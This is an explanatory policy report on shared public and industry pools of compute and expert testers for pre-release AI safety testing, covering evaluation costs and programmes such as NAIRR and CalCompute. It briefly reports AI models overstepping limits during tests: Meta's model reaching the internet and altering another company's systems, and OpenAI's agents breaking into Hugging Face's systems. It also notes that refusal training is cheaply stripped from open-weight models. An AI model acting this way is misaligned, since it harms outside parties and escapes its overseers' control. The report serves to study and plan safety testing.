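# Public and shared pools for AI safety testing and compute

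## What a shared testing pool is

A shared testing pool is a supply of computing power, specialist testers, or both that several AI developers can use to check their models for dangerous abilities. The public pays for it, the developers pay for it jointly, or the two share the cost. Several governments already run some of the components, such as institutes that test AI models and supercomputers open to outside researchers.

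A shared testing pool would help developers that lack the machines and staff to test their own models. One example would be a firm of about thirty people that has just trained a large language model and plans to release it as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download the trained parameters (the "weights") and run or alter the model on their own machines. Before release, someone should test whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The firm can't do this itself because its lease on the chips it used for training has ended and nobody on its staff has ever worked with a virus.

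The firm is invented, but its size is realistic. Arcee AI, a San Francisco startup with about 30 staff, trained its open-weight model Trinity Large on a budget of roughly $20 million, with a main training run of 33 days, according to Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China*. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on 2,048 Nvidia chips in a cluster that another company managed. According to the report, time and compute were so short that the team relied on one quick retrieval test in place of fuller measurement while extending the length of text the models could handle. Safety tests on such a budget would compete for the same chips and time. Arcee has since become larger than the example firm, and investors valued it at more than $1 billion by September 2026, as Dina (2026) reported in *Arcee AI raises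 Series B at a $1bn+ valuation*.

A developer that publishes a model's weights needs to test the model first, because users who hold copies can modify and redistribute it out of the developer's sight. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats such releases as irreversible for this reason. The developer also cannot count on the refusals it trained into the model. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra reports that her team stripped the safeguards from several open-weight models and found this easy and cheap. The thirty-person firm cannot look up how much testing is enough, since *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of open-weight AI across several jurisdictions, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when a release is safe.

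### What an evaluation consists of

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, which testers run to judge its risks. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is a good worked example because it describes the company's biological tests in detail. Reflection AI develops open-weight models and had raised more than $2 billion before it released its first, Beam, in November 2026.

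The work starts with test tasks. Reflection took most of its tasks from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation whose question sets cover molecular biology, virology and laboratory work with human pathogens. Specialists wrote and reviewed the questions. In the three multiple-choice sets, each question offers four to ten statements, and the model scores only if it selects every true statement and no false one. A model that guessed at random would succeed at most about once in sixteen tries, and far less often on questions with more statements.

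Testers then repeat each test, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Reflection ran Beam and twelve rival open-weight models through each automated test three times. Repetition was most clearly useful in a set of ten computer-based design tasks, where the model worked with software tools for up to two and a half hours per attempt. Beam passed 82 percent of the attempts it completed, but it solved all ten tasks at least once. The second result may matter more for judging misuse, since a person with bad intentions can try again.

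Scoring is easy where an answer key exists. On the virology questions, Beam scored 52 percent, against 21.1 percent for human experts. For free-form answers, Reflection had three other AI models grade each answer against an expert's marking guide and decide by majority. In a separate test of refusals, Beam turned down 64.6 percent of the high-risk biological requests it should have refused and responded properly to 97.2 percent of harmless ones.

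These scores don't measure whether a novice using the model could come close to producing a weapon. Assessing that requires expert judgement. Reflection hired an outside provider to recruit 20 people without a scientific education. Ten worked with Beam and ten with Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, and each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. The participants did no laboratory work. Two outside specialists helped a consultancy, Nemesys Insights, draw up a marking scheme with 14 weighted indicators, and a subject expert graded every plan. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi group 6.6, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero, and one Kimi user earned about 85 percent of that group's total.

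Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial is too small to support that conclusion firmly. One non-zero score among ten people is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent, and Reflection calls the result not statistically significant and only one input to its overall assessment. Even this small trial required recruiters, a consultancy, virus specialists and a company with money to pay them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes comprehensive studies of AI's effect on actual weapons development as rare, expensive and constrained by law and ethics.

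### Compute and testing capacity

The thirty-person firm has two shortages, and filling one does nothing for the other.

Compute means the specialised chips, and time on them, that developers need to train or run AI models. Nagar and Eaves (2025), in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, attribute the access problem for universities and other poorer users to the high price of these chips. Testing uses less compute than training but still a good deal. Reflection's five biological question sets hold 1,045 prompts, so running them three times on thirteen models produces more than 40,000 answers, some of them very long, which jury models must then grade. Open-weight models need more compute to test because users will be able to retrain them for harmful ends. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, argue that people who design misuse tests for such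 models need the same freedom to retrain them, which also takes chips. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that less wealthy researchers cannot afford large-scale testing and suggested that developers or governments provide shared infrastructure for it.

Testing capacity is everything else a safety test needs: tasks, staff to run them, experts in the relevant field, secure premises, and time before release. The experts are hard to replace. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes a biology test for which OpenAI had people with doctorates and at least a year of laboratory experience write out procedures that they had used themselves and that nobody could find online. Secure premises matter because a model can do damage during a test. Tech Policy Press reports that during a cybersecurity test of Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1, an outside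 vendor's misconfiguration let the model reach the internet and alter another company's systems. Outside testers also depend on the developer for access to the model, information about it, and enough time to work. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classifies their position by these three dimensions.

Designing tests and running them can fall to different institutions. In 2025 a network of government AI safety institutes jointly tested AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, while Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and prepared test data in Kiswahili. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found no documented case of Kenya running a model, but they note that this division of work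 does not settle whether Kenya could have repeated the tests alone. They also found the reverse in the network's joint exercises, where the European Union's AI Office ran tests that others had designed.

The imaginary firm would therefore need both chips and an expert. With only a grant of free chips, it could run the model but would have nobody to write the questions or read the answers, while a loaned virologist could write good questions but would have no hardware to run them on.

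### Pools, backstops and four ways to build one

A backstop is a supply that a developer can fall back on when it cannot provide its own. A pool works as a backstop only if it has what the developer lacks, admits that developer, and delivers before the release date. A firm that plans to publish in three weeks gets no help from a pool that has a six-month queue or lends chips only to universities.

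Pools can take four forms, which differ in who pays and in which of the two shortages they fill.

A government tester is a public body whose own staff examine developers' models. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the United Kingdom has the AI Security Institute (AISI). Government testers mainly supply testing capacity, including access to classified information about weapons, which private testers find hard to get. In July 2026, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber ability (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*).

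Public research compute is a stock of chips that a government owns or pays for and lends to approved users. Examples include the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot and California's planned CalCompute. Both are intended mostly for researchers, along with some small companies, and mainly lend machine time.

An industry-paid fund would collect money from developers and use it to hire testers, as in proposals for an assessment fund. Thurnherr and colleagues write that the companies can fairly carry most of the cost because they gain most from advanced AI, but that a tester who needs their repeat business has a reason to please them. A fund could weaken that incentive because the fund, not the developer, would hire the tester.

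Private owners could also pool compute directly, each setting aside some chips for other developers' safety tests. The closest existing example is NAIRR, but it is a government programme that organises donations of cloud credits and other resources from Microsoft, Nvidia and other firms. Owners who pooled chips among themselves would have to decide who gets to use them, and some applicants might be competitors.

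Charity also pays for some testing. RAND's *Canary*, a joint project with the evaluation group METR to study models before release, is funded largely by a grant from The Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme. It does similar work to a pool, but neither the public nor the developers as a group back it, so it depends on donors staying interested.

### The public option

Governments that offer AI testing or public compute must decide whether developers have to use them. One choice is a public option, a service that the state provides alongside private ones and that nobody has to use. Public libraries work this way, since people can buy books from a bookshop instead.

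Sitaraman and Pascal, in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, argue that the United States should apply the idea to AI by building and running its own data centres and models alongside private ones. They also insist that public capacity requires in-house staff, because decades of outsourcing have left agencies dependent on expensive consultants and less able to judge what they buy. This point applies especially to testing, which depends heavily on expert staff. In Inside AI Policy's *Leading Public-Interest Technologist Sees National Research Resource as a Potential Foundation*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier also argued for public AI. He likened it to roads and the post, and expected it to set a standard that private services would have to beat. The proposals differ on how far the state should go, as Schneier does not think governments need to own the whole supply chain.

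Both proposals concern building and running AI, and extending them to safety testing is a considerable step. Someone who doesn't use the public library loses only its benefits, but when a developer doesn't use a public tester, other people may be harmed. An optional testing service can therefore be excellent and still miss the model that most needed a test.

### Who joins, and how they behave afterwards

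Insurance economists call that weakness adverse selection, the tendency of a voluntary scheme to attract the members who cost it most or to miss those it most needs. A dental plan that anyone may join at a flat price draws people who already know they need a crown, while people with healthy teeth stay out. In a testing pool, the models that take the most work to test could fill the queue, and the least careful developers could fail to apply at all. The second problem is more dangerous, and it would be hard to notice while the queue was full.

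Moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears part of the consequences, arises after a developer joins the pool. A driver with full damage cover on a hire car, for example, might squeeze it into a parking space they would never try with their own. Similarly, a developer that expects the pool to catch its mistakes might put off hiring a biosecurity team, or treat a clean result as a reason to stop looking for problems. The pool could then help prolong the gap in testing it was meant to fill.

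Anyone who sets up or judges a pool has three questions to settle. The first is whether the pool can serve as a backstop, with the right resources ready for the right developer in time. The second is how members should join and leave, so that careless developers don't stay outside and departing ones don't escape their obligations. The third is whether the experience of insurers, who have long pooled risks that no single company could carry, applies to frontier models. These are general-purpose systems at or near the most capable level of their time, and one failure could harm people far beyond the pool's members.

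## Finding out which developers lack what

Before buying chips or hiring testers, anyone planning a shared pool should work out what a proper set of tests costs and which of those costs each kind of developer cannot cover alone.

### What one set of tests costs

The cost of testing one model before release is roughly:

> (tasks × attempts × tokens per attempt × price per token) + human comparison runs + expert staff + secure premises

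The part in brackets is the price of running the model. Cloud companies charge for models by the token, a short piece of text that is often a word or part of one. In human comparison runs, people attempt the same work, which shows how hard a task is or how much the model helps. The last two items are the specialists and the isolated machines and rooms required for safe testing.

Suppose the imaginary thirty-person firm wants to test its open-weight model for biological and cyber risks. It can estimate the cost partly from published figures. METR reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it makes six runs at each task and about 1,000 runs in all, which implies roughly 170 tasks. MLE-Bench, a test built from 75 machine-learning competitions, is a useful guide to the length of an attempt. OpenAI's model o1-preview used about 1.9 million tokens per competition, based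 on the totals in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The article also prices an hour on an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, at $2.50. If eight of these chips processed 20 million tokens an hour, which is a guess about the firm's model, a million tokens would cost $1.

In a July 2026 study, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR assumed that skilled labour costs $150 an hour. The figure of eight hours per person matches a pilot in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), where each participant had that long to speed up a piece of software with an AI model's help. The novice trial is twice the size of the one Reflection AI ran for Beam. Because users can alter an open-weight model, the firm tests three versions: the model as released, a copy trained to stop refusing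 requests, and a copy retrained on biology texts.

Every number in the middle column below is an assumption. The staffing, novices' pay, retraining time and cost of premises are not based on published figures.

| Item | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | 170 tasks × 6 attempts × 2 million tokens × $1 per million, for 3 versions | $6,120 |
| Retraining two copies | 64 chips × 72 hours × $2.50 | $11,520 |
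| Skilled people attempting new tasks | 20 tasks × 3 people × 8 hours × $150 | $72,000 |
| Novice trial | 40 people × 5 hours × $50 | $10,000 |
| Expert staff | 4 people × 8 weeks × 40 hours × $150 | $192,000 |
| Secure premises | Lump sum | $50,000 |
| Total | | $341,640 |

On these assumptions, chips make up about 5 percent of the bill and people about 80 percent. A pool that lent the firm chips for free would save it less than $18,000.

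The proportions change with the kind of model and task. At the list price of Claude Opus 4.1, an older and expensive Anthropic model, the same runs would cost about $41,000 per version instead of about $2,000. Long research tasks cost far more. In the study The Decoder describes, METR allowed up to $10,000 per run on a single problem, including the chips for the AI models' experiments. Six runs at that limit on each of 20 tasks would cost $1.2 million, several times the rest of the bill. A planner therefore has to decide which dangers the pool will test for before deciding how many chips it needs.

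AI models can't yet replace the expert staff. METR recently asked models to design new evaluations, and the METR employees who scored the designs found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Much of the labor cost, however, comes from making tasks, which several developers can share. If ten firms shared the 20 new tasks in the example, each would pay $7,200 for skilled comparison runs instead of $72,000. Sharing would not reduce the cost of the novice trial, because each model needs its own. The tasks would also have to stay secret, because a developer that sees them can train its model on them.

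### Published costs

Most published figures for the cost of testing cover only running the model, so they understate the full cost. Hugging Face puts the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which ran nine models through nine sets of tasks, at about $40,000. That paid for 21,730 runs, or less than $2 each. Harder tests cost more. One pass through PaperBench, which requires a model to reproduce the results of 20 research papers, costs about $9,500.

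Repeating tests multiplies these costs. On one test of customer-service tasks, a model's success rate fell from 60 percent on a single run to 25 percent when it had to succeed consistently over eight runs. Running everything on the leaderboard eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. For traditional question sets, researchers can reduce the computing by a factor of 100 or more by using fewer questions, and still rank the models in nearly the same order. For tasks in which a model works through many steps with software tools, the best reduction is a factor of about 2 to 3.5.

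Human experts can cost far more than chip time. METR's RE-Bench consists of seven research-engineering problems, and a single pass by an AI model uses between $140 and $840 of chip time. To learn how hard the problems were, METR also collected 71 attempts by human experts. If each attempt took the full eight hours allowed, at $150 an hour, the attempts cost about $85,000.

*The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (Wilson, 2024) gives an older estimate that still circulates in policy debates. It put the cost of a high-quality set of pre-release evaluations at around $235,000, or 0.12 percent of the estimated $191 million cost of training Google's Gemini, and concluded that testing was too cheap to slow innovation or drive small firms from the market. Test tasks were much shorter then, and the ratio fits only the largest developers. Arcee spent roughly $20 million on Trinity Large; $235,000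 is 1.2 percent of that, and the bill in the worked example is 1.7 percent. A firm of Arcee's size could probably find the money.

### Why costs rise as tasks lengthen

Testers learn little about a model that passes every part of a test. As models improve, testers therefore need harder tasks, which are usually longer.

METR measures this with the time horizon, the length of task that a model would complete half the time. It first pays skilled people to attempt each task and takes the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. It then runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve relating task length to the model's chance of success, and reads off the length at which that chance is 50 percent. The model usually works several times faster than the people.

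The method needs some tasks the model can solve and some it can't. If a model solves nearly everything, few failures remain to show where its success rate falls. METR warns that its older set of tasks gives unreliable results above 16 hours. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could only place its horizon between 5 and 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

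METR has since added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. In the worked example, having three people attempt each of 20 eight-hour tasks cost $72,000; with 27-hour tasks, it would cost $243,000. Doubling every 3.6 months means a tenfold rise in a year, so if the trend held, tasks at the frontier in late 2027 would take about 270 hours per attempt, and the same exercise would cost $2.4 million. Open-weight publishers have a little more time, because AISI estimates that their best models trail the closed ones by some months in cyber ability.

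Token costs also rise on longer tasks, but they remain the smaller expense. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, calculates that current models complete tasks at their 50 percent horizon for roughly 3 percent of the cost of a human. On a 27-hour task, a model would cost about $120, while a human paid $150 an hour would cost $4,050.

Testers can save money by hiring fewer people per task or by estimating how long a human would take, as METR already does for some tasks, but the results are less accurate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent however the human times were treated, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size is tolerable for following a trend, but much less so for deciding whether a particular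 model has crossed a danger line.

### Time and access

Money can't make up for a short testing period. Testers told Axios in July 2026 that developers were giving them far less time before release, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Several outside groups often had to share one usage-capped connection to the model, so they hit the limit before they could run large tests. They also complained that larger tests used more and more compute. EquiStamp, a testing company, had received a request for a harder cybersecurity test built on unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said that information on one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. One purchase would add 15 to 30 percent to the bill in the worked example.

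These are the testers' own accounts, and testers have an interest in more time and access, but published evidence supports them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* found that outside evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and another week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

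METR's description of its own work shows why a week is too short. Its 1,000 or so runs should take about a day, but the testing system breaks, tasks need repair, and several people must check whether the model cheated. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks, even with tasks METR already has. According to *Expanding External Access*, testers with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses because they have no time to design a new test or repeat a failed one. However, a longer period can delay a release, and the developer may change the model while testers are still examining it.

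Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios that testing periods are short and access is limited because the arrangement is voluntary. Testers depend on developers' goodwill and have to keep it.

### Four groups of developers

Leading laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have chips, staff and money, but they lack outside judgement that they don't control, and their testers lack time.

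Smaller developers of general models can rent chips, though perhaps not at short notice once a training lease has ended. They mainly lack specialists. A firm that releases one or two large models a year has no steady work for a virologist, and if it hires a consultant who takes eight weeks to write and run tests, it may miss its release date. This group gains most from shared staff and shared tasks, because each member needs them only occasionally.

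Open-weight publishers can be large or small, and they also include the thirty-person firm. They need extra chips to retrain their models the way a hostile user would. Outside testers have extra work too, because METR has to find a company that runs an open model correctly and keeps no record of METR's private tasks. Even a rich publisher can lack suitable tasks. Cisco, a large maker of network equipment, told Axios that it had built its own test for its new open security models because existing tests couldn't measure them well. Open-weight publishers can't recall a model after release, but they set their own timetable, so they can wait for a test result first.

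For companies that adapt other developers' models, testing can cost far more than the adaptation itself. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, estimate that the final training run for one well-known adaptation, in which DeepSeek retrained Meta's Llama on the outputs of its own larger model, probably cost less than $1,000. A full set of tests at the price in the worked example would cost more than 300 times as much. These companies mostly lack information about what the original developer tested, how, and with what result. Hugging Face complains that testers seldom publish detailed results in a form that others can reuse, so several groups pay for the same evaluation. A pool could keep those records and let the adapter repeat only the tests that its changes might affect. The adapter would always need to repeat the tests of refusals,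 since a small amount of retraining can remove them.

### Whether leading laboratories need a backstop

The leading laboratories can pay for their own tests, so on money alone they could be left out of a pool. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October 2026, at list prices. A hundred days of one researcher's use at that rate would pay for Wilson's whole set of evaluations.

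Each laboratory decides how much of its wealth to spend on safety, and that decision can change quickly. OpenAI reports that the time its researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September 2026. Growth picked up after July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models the choice for chips. A laboratory divides its compute among research that makes models more capable, research that makes them safer, and service to customers. The starting shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent, so any extra compute for safety has to come from capability research or from customers. Safety research builds knowledge that lowers the danger from then on, but with diminishing returns. If *s* is the safety share in percent, the speed of learning compared with the start is:

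> ½ + ½ × √(*s* / 5)

The fixed half stands for what the laboratory learns without setting chips aside, for example by studying models already in use. Doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

Gan then supposes that a regulator lets customers lose 11.5 percent of the value of their service during a period of rapid AI progress. Their share of compute falls from 45 to about 35 percent, and the share for safety rises from 5 to nearly 15 percent. Customers lose less value than compute because, in the model, they give up their least valuable uses first. The chance of a catastrophic loss of control falls from 75 to 58 percent, or to 51 percent if the laboratory does most of the extra safety work early. Gan takes the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as an assumption rather than an estimate. If the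 chance starts at 25 percent instead, it falls to 14 percent with early safety work.

The comparison between sources of compute is more useful here than the probabilities. Taking chips from capability research delays better models, while taking them from customers delays no new capability. But Gan finds that a laboratory gives up less by taking them from capability research once that research uses more than about 64 percent of its compute. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, although that includes free users and internal use. Safety used about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute in one week of 2026.

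Safety research in Gan's model includes much more than testing, and the model assumes that a regulator can see and enforce the division of chips. A planner therefore can't use it to decide how much a laboratory should spend on evaluations, but it shows that a laboratory short of safety compute has other compute to draw on. In a filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", meaning that it can move chips from one use to another. If a public programme gave such a company chips for safety tests, the company could move an equal number of its own to capability research, and the public would have paid for faster development.

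Independence is harder for a laboratory to supply, because it can withdraw anything it provides. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes how four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 to judge how far AI was speeding up the company's research. That is long for this kind of review, but Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the material could help other developers speed up their own work. METR could state its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on hidden evidence, but outsiders can't check the reasoning.

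Leading laboratories therefore need a different kind of backstop than the thirty-person firm does. A pool could offer them testers whom they neither choose nor pay directly, with a guaranteed number of weeks and enough access to the model to use that time. The laboratories don't need free chips, and they would still have to provide most of the compute for the tests because their unreleased models normally run on their own machines.

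### Whether small firms should be exempt

Smaller companies have their own reason to want an exemption where the law requires testing. Appenzeller and Perault, who write for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argue that rules written for giants would make startups divert money from their products to compliance and leave the market to the largest companies. Their employer invests in startups, but parts of the argument are strong. Lawmakers often try to spare small firms with a threshold based on the compute or money used in training. Compute thresholds go out of date as chips improve. Cost thresholds are hard to apply when one company trains a base model and another adapts it, and they can catch a startup that has spent most of its investors' money on a single model. Appenzeller and Perault prefer a threshold based on revenue, because a company with large sales can afford lawyers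 and auditors.

The opposing argument is that a model's danger depends on what it can do, not on the size of its developer. A model that could guide a novice through making a virus is equally dangerous whether its developer employs thirty people or thousands. The argument rests mainly on a point Appenzeller and Perault make themselves, that small teams build costly and successful models. Revenue is an especially poor guide for open-weight models, since their publishers give the main product away. A rule based on sales might well have exempted Reflection AI's Beam, despite the company's billions in investment.

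Appenzeller and Perault would answer that governments should regulate how people use AI instead of how companies develop it. That works when a regulator can inspect a business that sells a service, such as a hiring tool, but it works badly when someone downloads a model and runs it at home.

A duty based on capability is hard to apply because nobody knows what a model can do until someone tests it. Testers can run cheap tests on every model and save the expensive ones for those that score high, as researchers already do with large question sets. In the worked example, one round of automated tests costs about $2,000 per version in chip time, provided that someone supplies the tasks and reads the results. Even a very small firm could afford that. The remaining $300,000 or more would be spent only on models that scored high enough to cause concern.

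Any developer with a dangerously capable model should therefore have to test it, whatever the company's size. Smaller companies should have a better claim on the pool for help paying for those tests.

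## Using public compute as a backstop

Governments and charities already lend compute to researchers, so setting some of it aside for safety tests might be the quickest way to start a shared pool. Free chips would save the thirty-person firm little money, but it could still have trouble finding chips at short notice. Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster, reports that large cloud providers often prefer long contracts with the biggest AI laboratories, while smaller companies struggle to find capacity. Testing larger models also takes far more chips, and a full set of tests on a very large open-weight model can use about $100,000 worth of chip time.

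To serve as a backstop, a compute programme must admit the developer, have enough chips ready in time, set conditions the developer can meet, and allow its machines to be used for safety testing.

### The US National AI Research Resource

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds research, launched the NAIRR pilot in January 2024. The pilot gives researchers and teachers time on university supercomputers and on machines that companies donate. By September 2026 it had supported more than 800 research projects, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology.

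In August 2025, Nagar and Eaves estimated NAIRR's capacity at 3.77 exaFLOPS (3.77 billion billion calculations a second), roughly equal to 5,000 H100 chips. A newer count is much lower. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) lists the chips in each federally supported system, which include 1,360 of the H100 generation and about 2,100 older Nvidia chips. Companies donate additional resources, but they can stop giving. In September 2025, the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google were all "on pause".

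A private company may not qualify for NAIRR. Michael and Middelkoop write only that commercial organisations "may be eligible". Microsoft, one of the donors, says startups and small businesses are eligible only if they have federal grants. The thirty-person firm is funded by investors, so NAIRR would probably turn it away.

Successful applicants must share their results openly, file progress reports and finish within 12 months. NAIRR publishes each project's title, summary and leader's name. Applicants can submit a three-page proposal at any time, and reviewers consider proposals about once a month. NAIRR notifies successful applicants within three months, and setting up access takes another one to three weeks. For small start-up projects, NAIRR promises a review within two weeks, but it caps their compute and limits them to one machine for up to three months.

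Safety testing is a recognised use of the pilot, whose examples include benchmarking existing models for "capabilities, security, and trust". One of the pilot's priority areas covers research that makes AI more secure and easier to interpret.

In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run a NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. UC San Diego's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026) lists the center's duties, which include coordinating the owners of the machines, building a single national portal, training and supporting users, and turning the pilot into a lasting service. The award does not pay for more chips, and none of the duties involves testing models. Building a testing pool on NAIRR also carries a political risk, because Congress has not made the programme permanent, although a bipartisan group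 of senators reintroduced a bill to do so in 2026.

### NSF's regional hubs

In August 2026, NSF announced a $100 million programme of State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs. It will support up to ten hubs at first, each a group of universities, local governments, charities and companies that combine their computing resources. NSF pays for coordination, technical staff and teacher training. The partners provide the machines, so the hubs' total compute depends on what they contribute.

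The hubs are for researchers, students and educators in each region. The plan describes companies as donors and as local employers who need trained workers. The announcement does not mention safety testing. First proposals were due on 4 November 2026, according to NSF's *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026), so a hub is unlikely to lend compute before 2027.

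The programme could still help a testing pool indirectly. NSF encourages the hubs to connect with NAIRR so that they can share resources when local demand exceeds supply. Safety tests can create such demand, because a developer needs many chips for a few weeks and then none for months.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

EuroHPC is a joint European programme that shares supercomputers such as Finland's LUMI and Italy's Leonardo. It has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027 and is more open to business than NAIRR. According to Nagar and Eaves, researchers use the machines for free, and companies can take part if they commit to publishing their results.

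In late 2024 the European Union added its AI Factories, supercomputing centres that also support local AI companies. The plan was to have 15 of them by 2026, with nine new supercomputers that would triple EuroHPC's capacity for AI. The AI Factories are open to startups and established companies as well as researchers, which would suit a small European developer. But they reportedly concentrate on fields such as health and manufacturing. A developer that wanted computing time to test whether its model could help someone make a weapon would have to argue that testing is a normal part of building a product.

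The United Kingdom's AI Research Resource consists of publicly funded AI supercomputers. One of them, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 H100-generation Nvidia chips, which makes it about as large as the higher estimate for the whole of NAIRR. When the government announced plans for it in 2023, it promised priority access to its new AI safety institute, now AISI. Safety testing is therefore an established use, but a developer would benefit by giving its model to AISI and would not need compute of its own.

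### Charitable compute

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, lends out a cluster of 256 A100 chips, the generation before the H100, specifically for research on machine learning safety. Use of the cluster is free and includes help from a support team. One project used it to retrain Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars, which cut the rate at which the model refused harmful instructions to below 1 percent. An open-weight publisher could use the cluster for the same kind of test.

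A company can't simply apply, though. In September 2025, CAIS accepted new outside applicants only if they had AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. Eligible researchers apply by email, which is much simpler than applying to NAIRR, but the cluster is much smaller.

Other donors give more. In May 2026, the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori, was buying $108.3 million of computing time from the cloud company CoreWeave, according to CNA's *Nvidia CEO's foundation buys $108 million of AI computing from CoreWeave*. At $2.50 per chip-hour, that would rent about 5,000 H100s for a year. The foundation is giving the time to universities and other nonprofit institutes for science and AI research, so a commercial developer would need a nonprofit partner to use it for tests.

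### CalCompute

California has come closest to planning public compute with safety testing in mind, but it has not yet built any. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the state's 2025 law on frontier AI safety, sets up a process for designing a public cloud computing cluster called CalCompute but does not create the cluster.

The law's text, as printed by Counsel Stack, places a consortium of 14 unpaid members inside the state's Government Operations Agency. Four members come from universities and national laboratories, four are technology experts, three represent labour organisations and three public-interest groups. They must write a framework for CalCompute, which must include a cloud platform that it fully owns and hosts, and staff to run it and help people use it. The consortium must try to place CalCompute within the University of California.

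The agency must send the consortium's report to the state legislature by 1 January 2027. The report must cover what computing resources California already has, what CalCompute would cost and who might pay, how to govern it, and how to decide which users and projects it will support. It is therefore still undecided whether a private developer could apply, and on what terms. The law calls for AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" but does not mention testing models.

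The whole section takes effect only if the legislature funds it. The UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, wrote in May 2026 that the state could not form the consortium without that funding. A budget review that month left CalCompute out. An independent group that had been working with the agency then formed its own consortium, with the agency's approval, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026). The new consortium includes researchers from seven California universities.

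The group's report had not appeared by 1 December 2026, and StateScoop expected it by 1 January. It won't have the legal standing of the report SB 53 describes, because the section requiring that report has no force without funding.

The idea of using CalCompute for safety tests comes from a separate state report the agency published on 16 November 2026. The report recommends a publicly owned cluster that independent researchers could use to test advanced AI systems and their safeguards. A surcharge on the fees developers pay auditors would fund the cluster. During his campaign, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra supported funding CalCompute, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

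Testers would have to compete with other users for computing time. Daniel Romo, who directs the independent consortium, told StateScoop that he supports independent testing but considers it a small part of CalCompute's purpose. The consortium also wants to serve universities, nonprofits and community groups that cannot afford commercial AI. Unless the eventual rules reserve some capacity for safety tests, a developer with an urgent release could have to wait behind these other users.

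### National Compute

National Compute, a new American company, is trying to pool privately owned computing capacity. Antena 3, summarising a Politico report from October 2026, describes a network of chips from several laboratories and cloud companies. Customers can buy what they need, reserve large blocks, or connect their own machines, and they pay only for what they use. Its supporters include chip makers, universities, and the cloud companies Vultr and Crusoe.

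The company aims to bring together 2 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2030 and has lined up 750 megawatts so far, according to a company document that Politico saw. These figures include planned capacity as well as working machines. If each H100 draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, 750 megawatts could power 500,000 of them, or 100 times the higher estimate for NAIRR.

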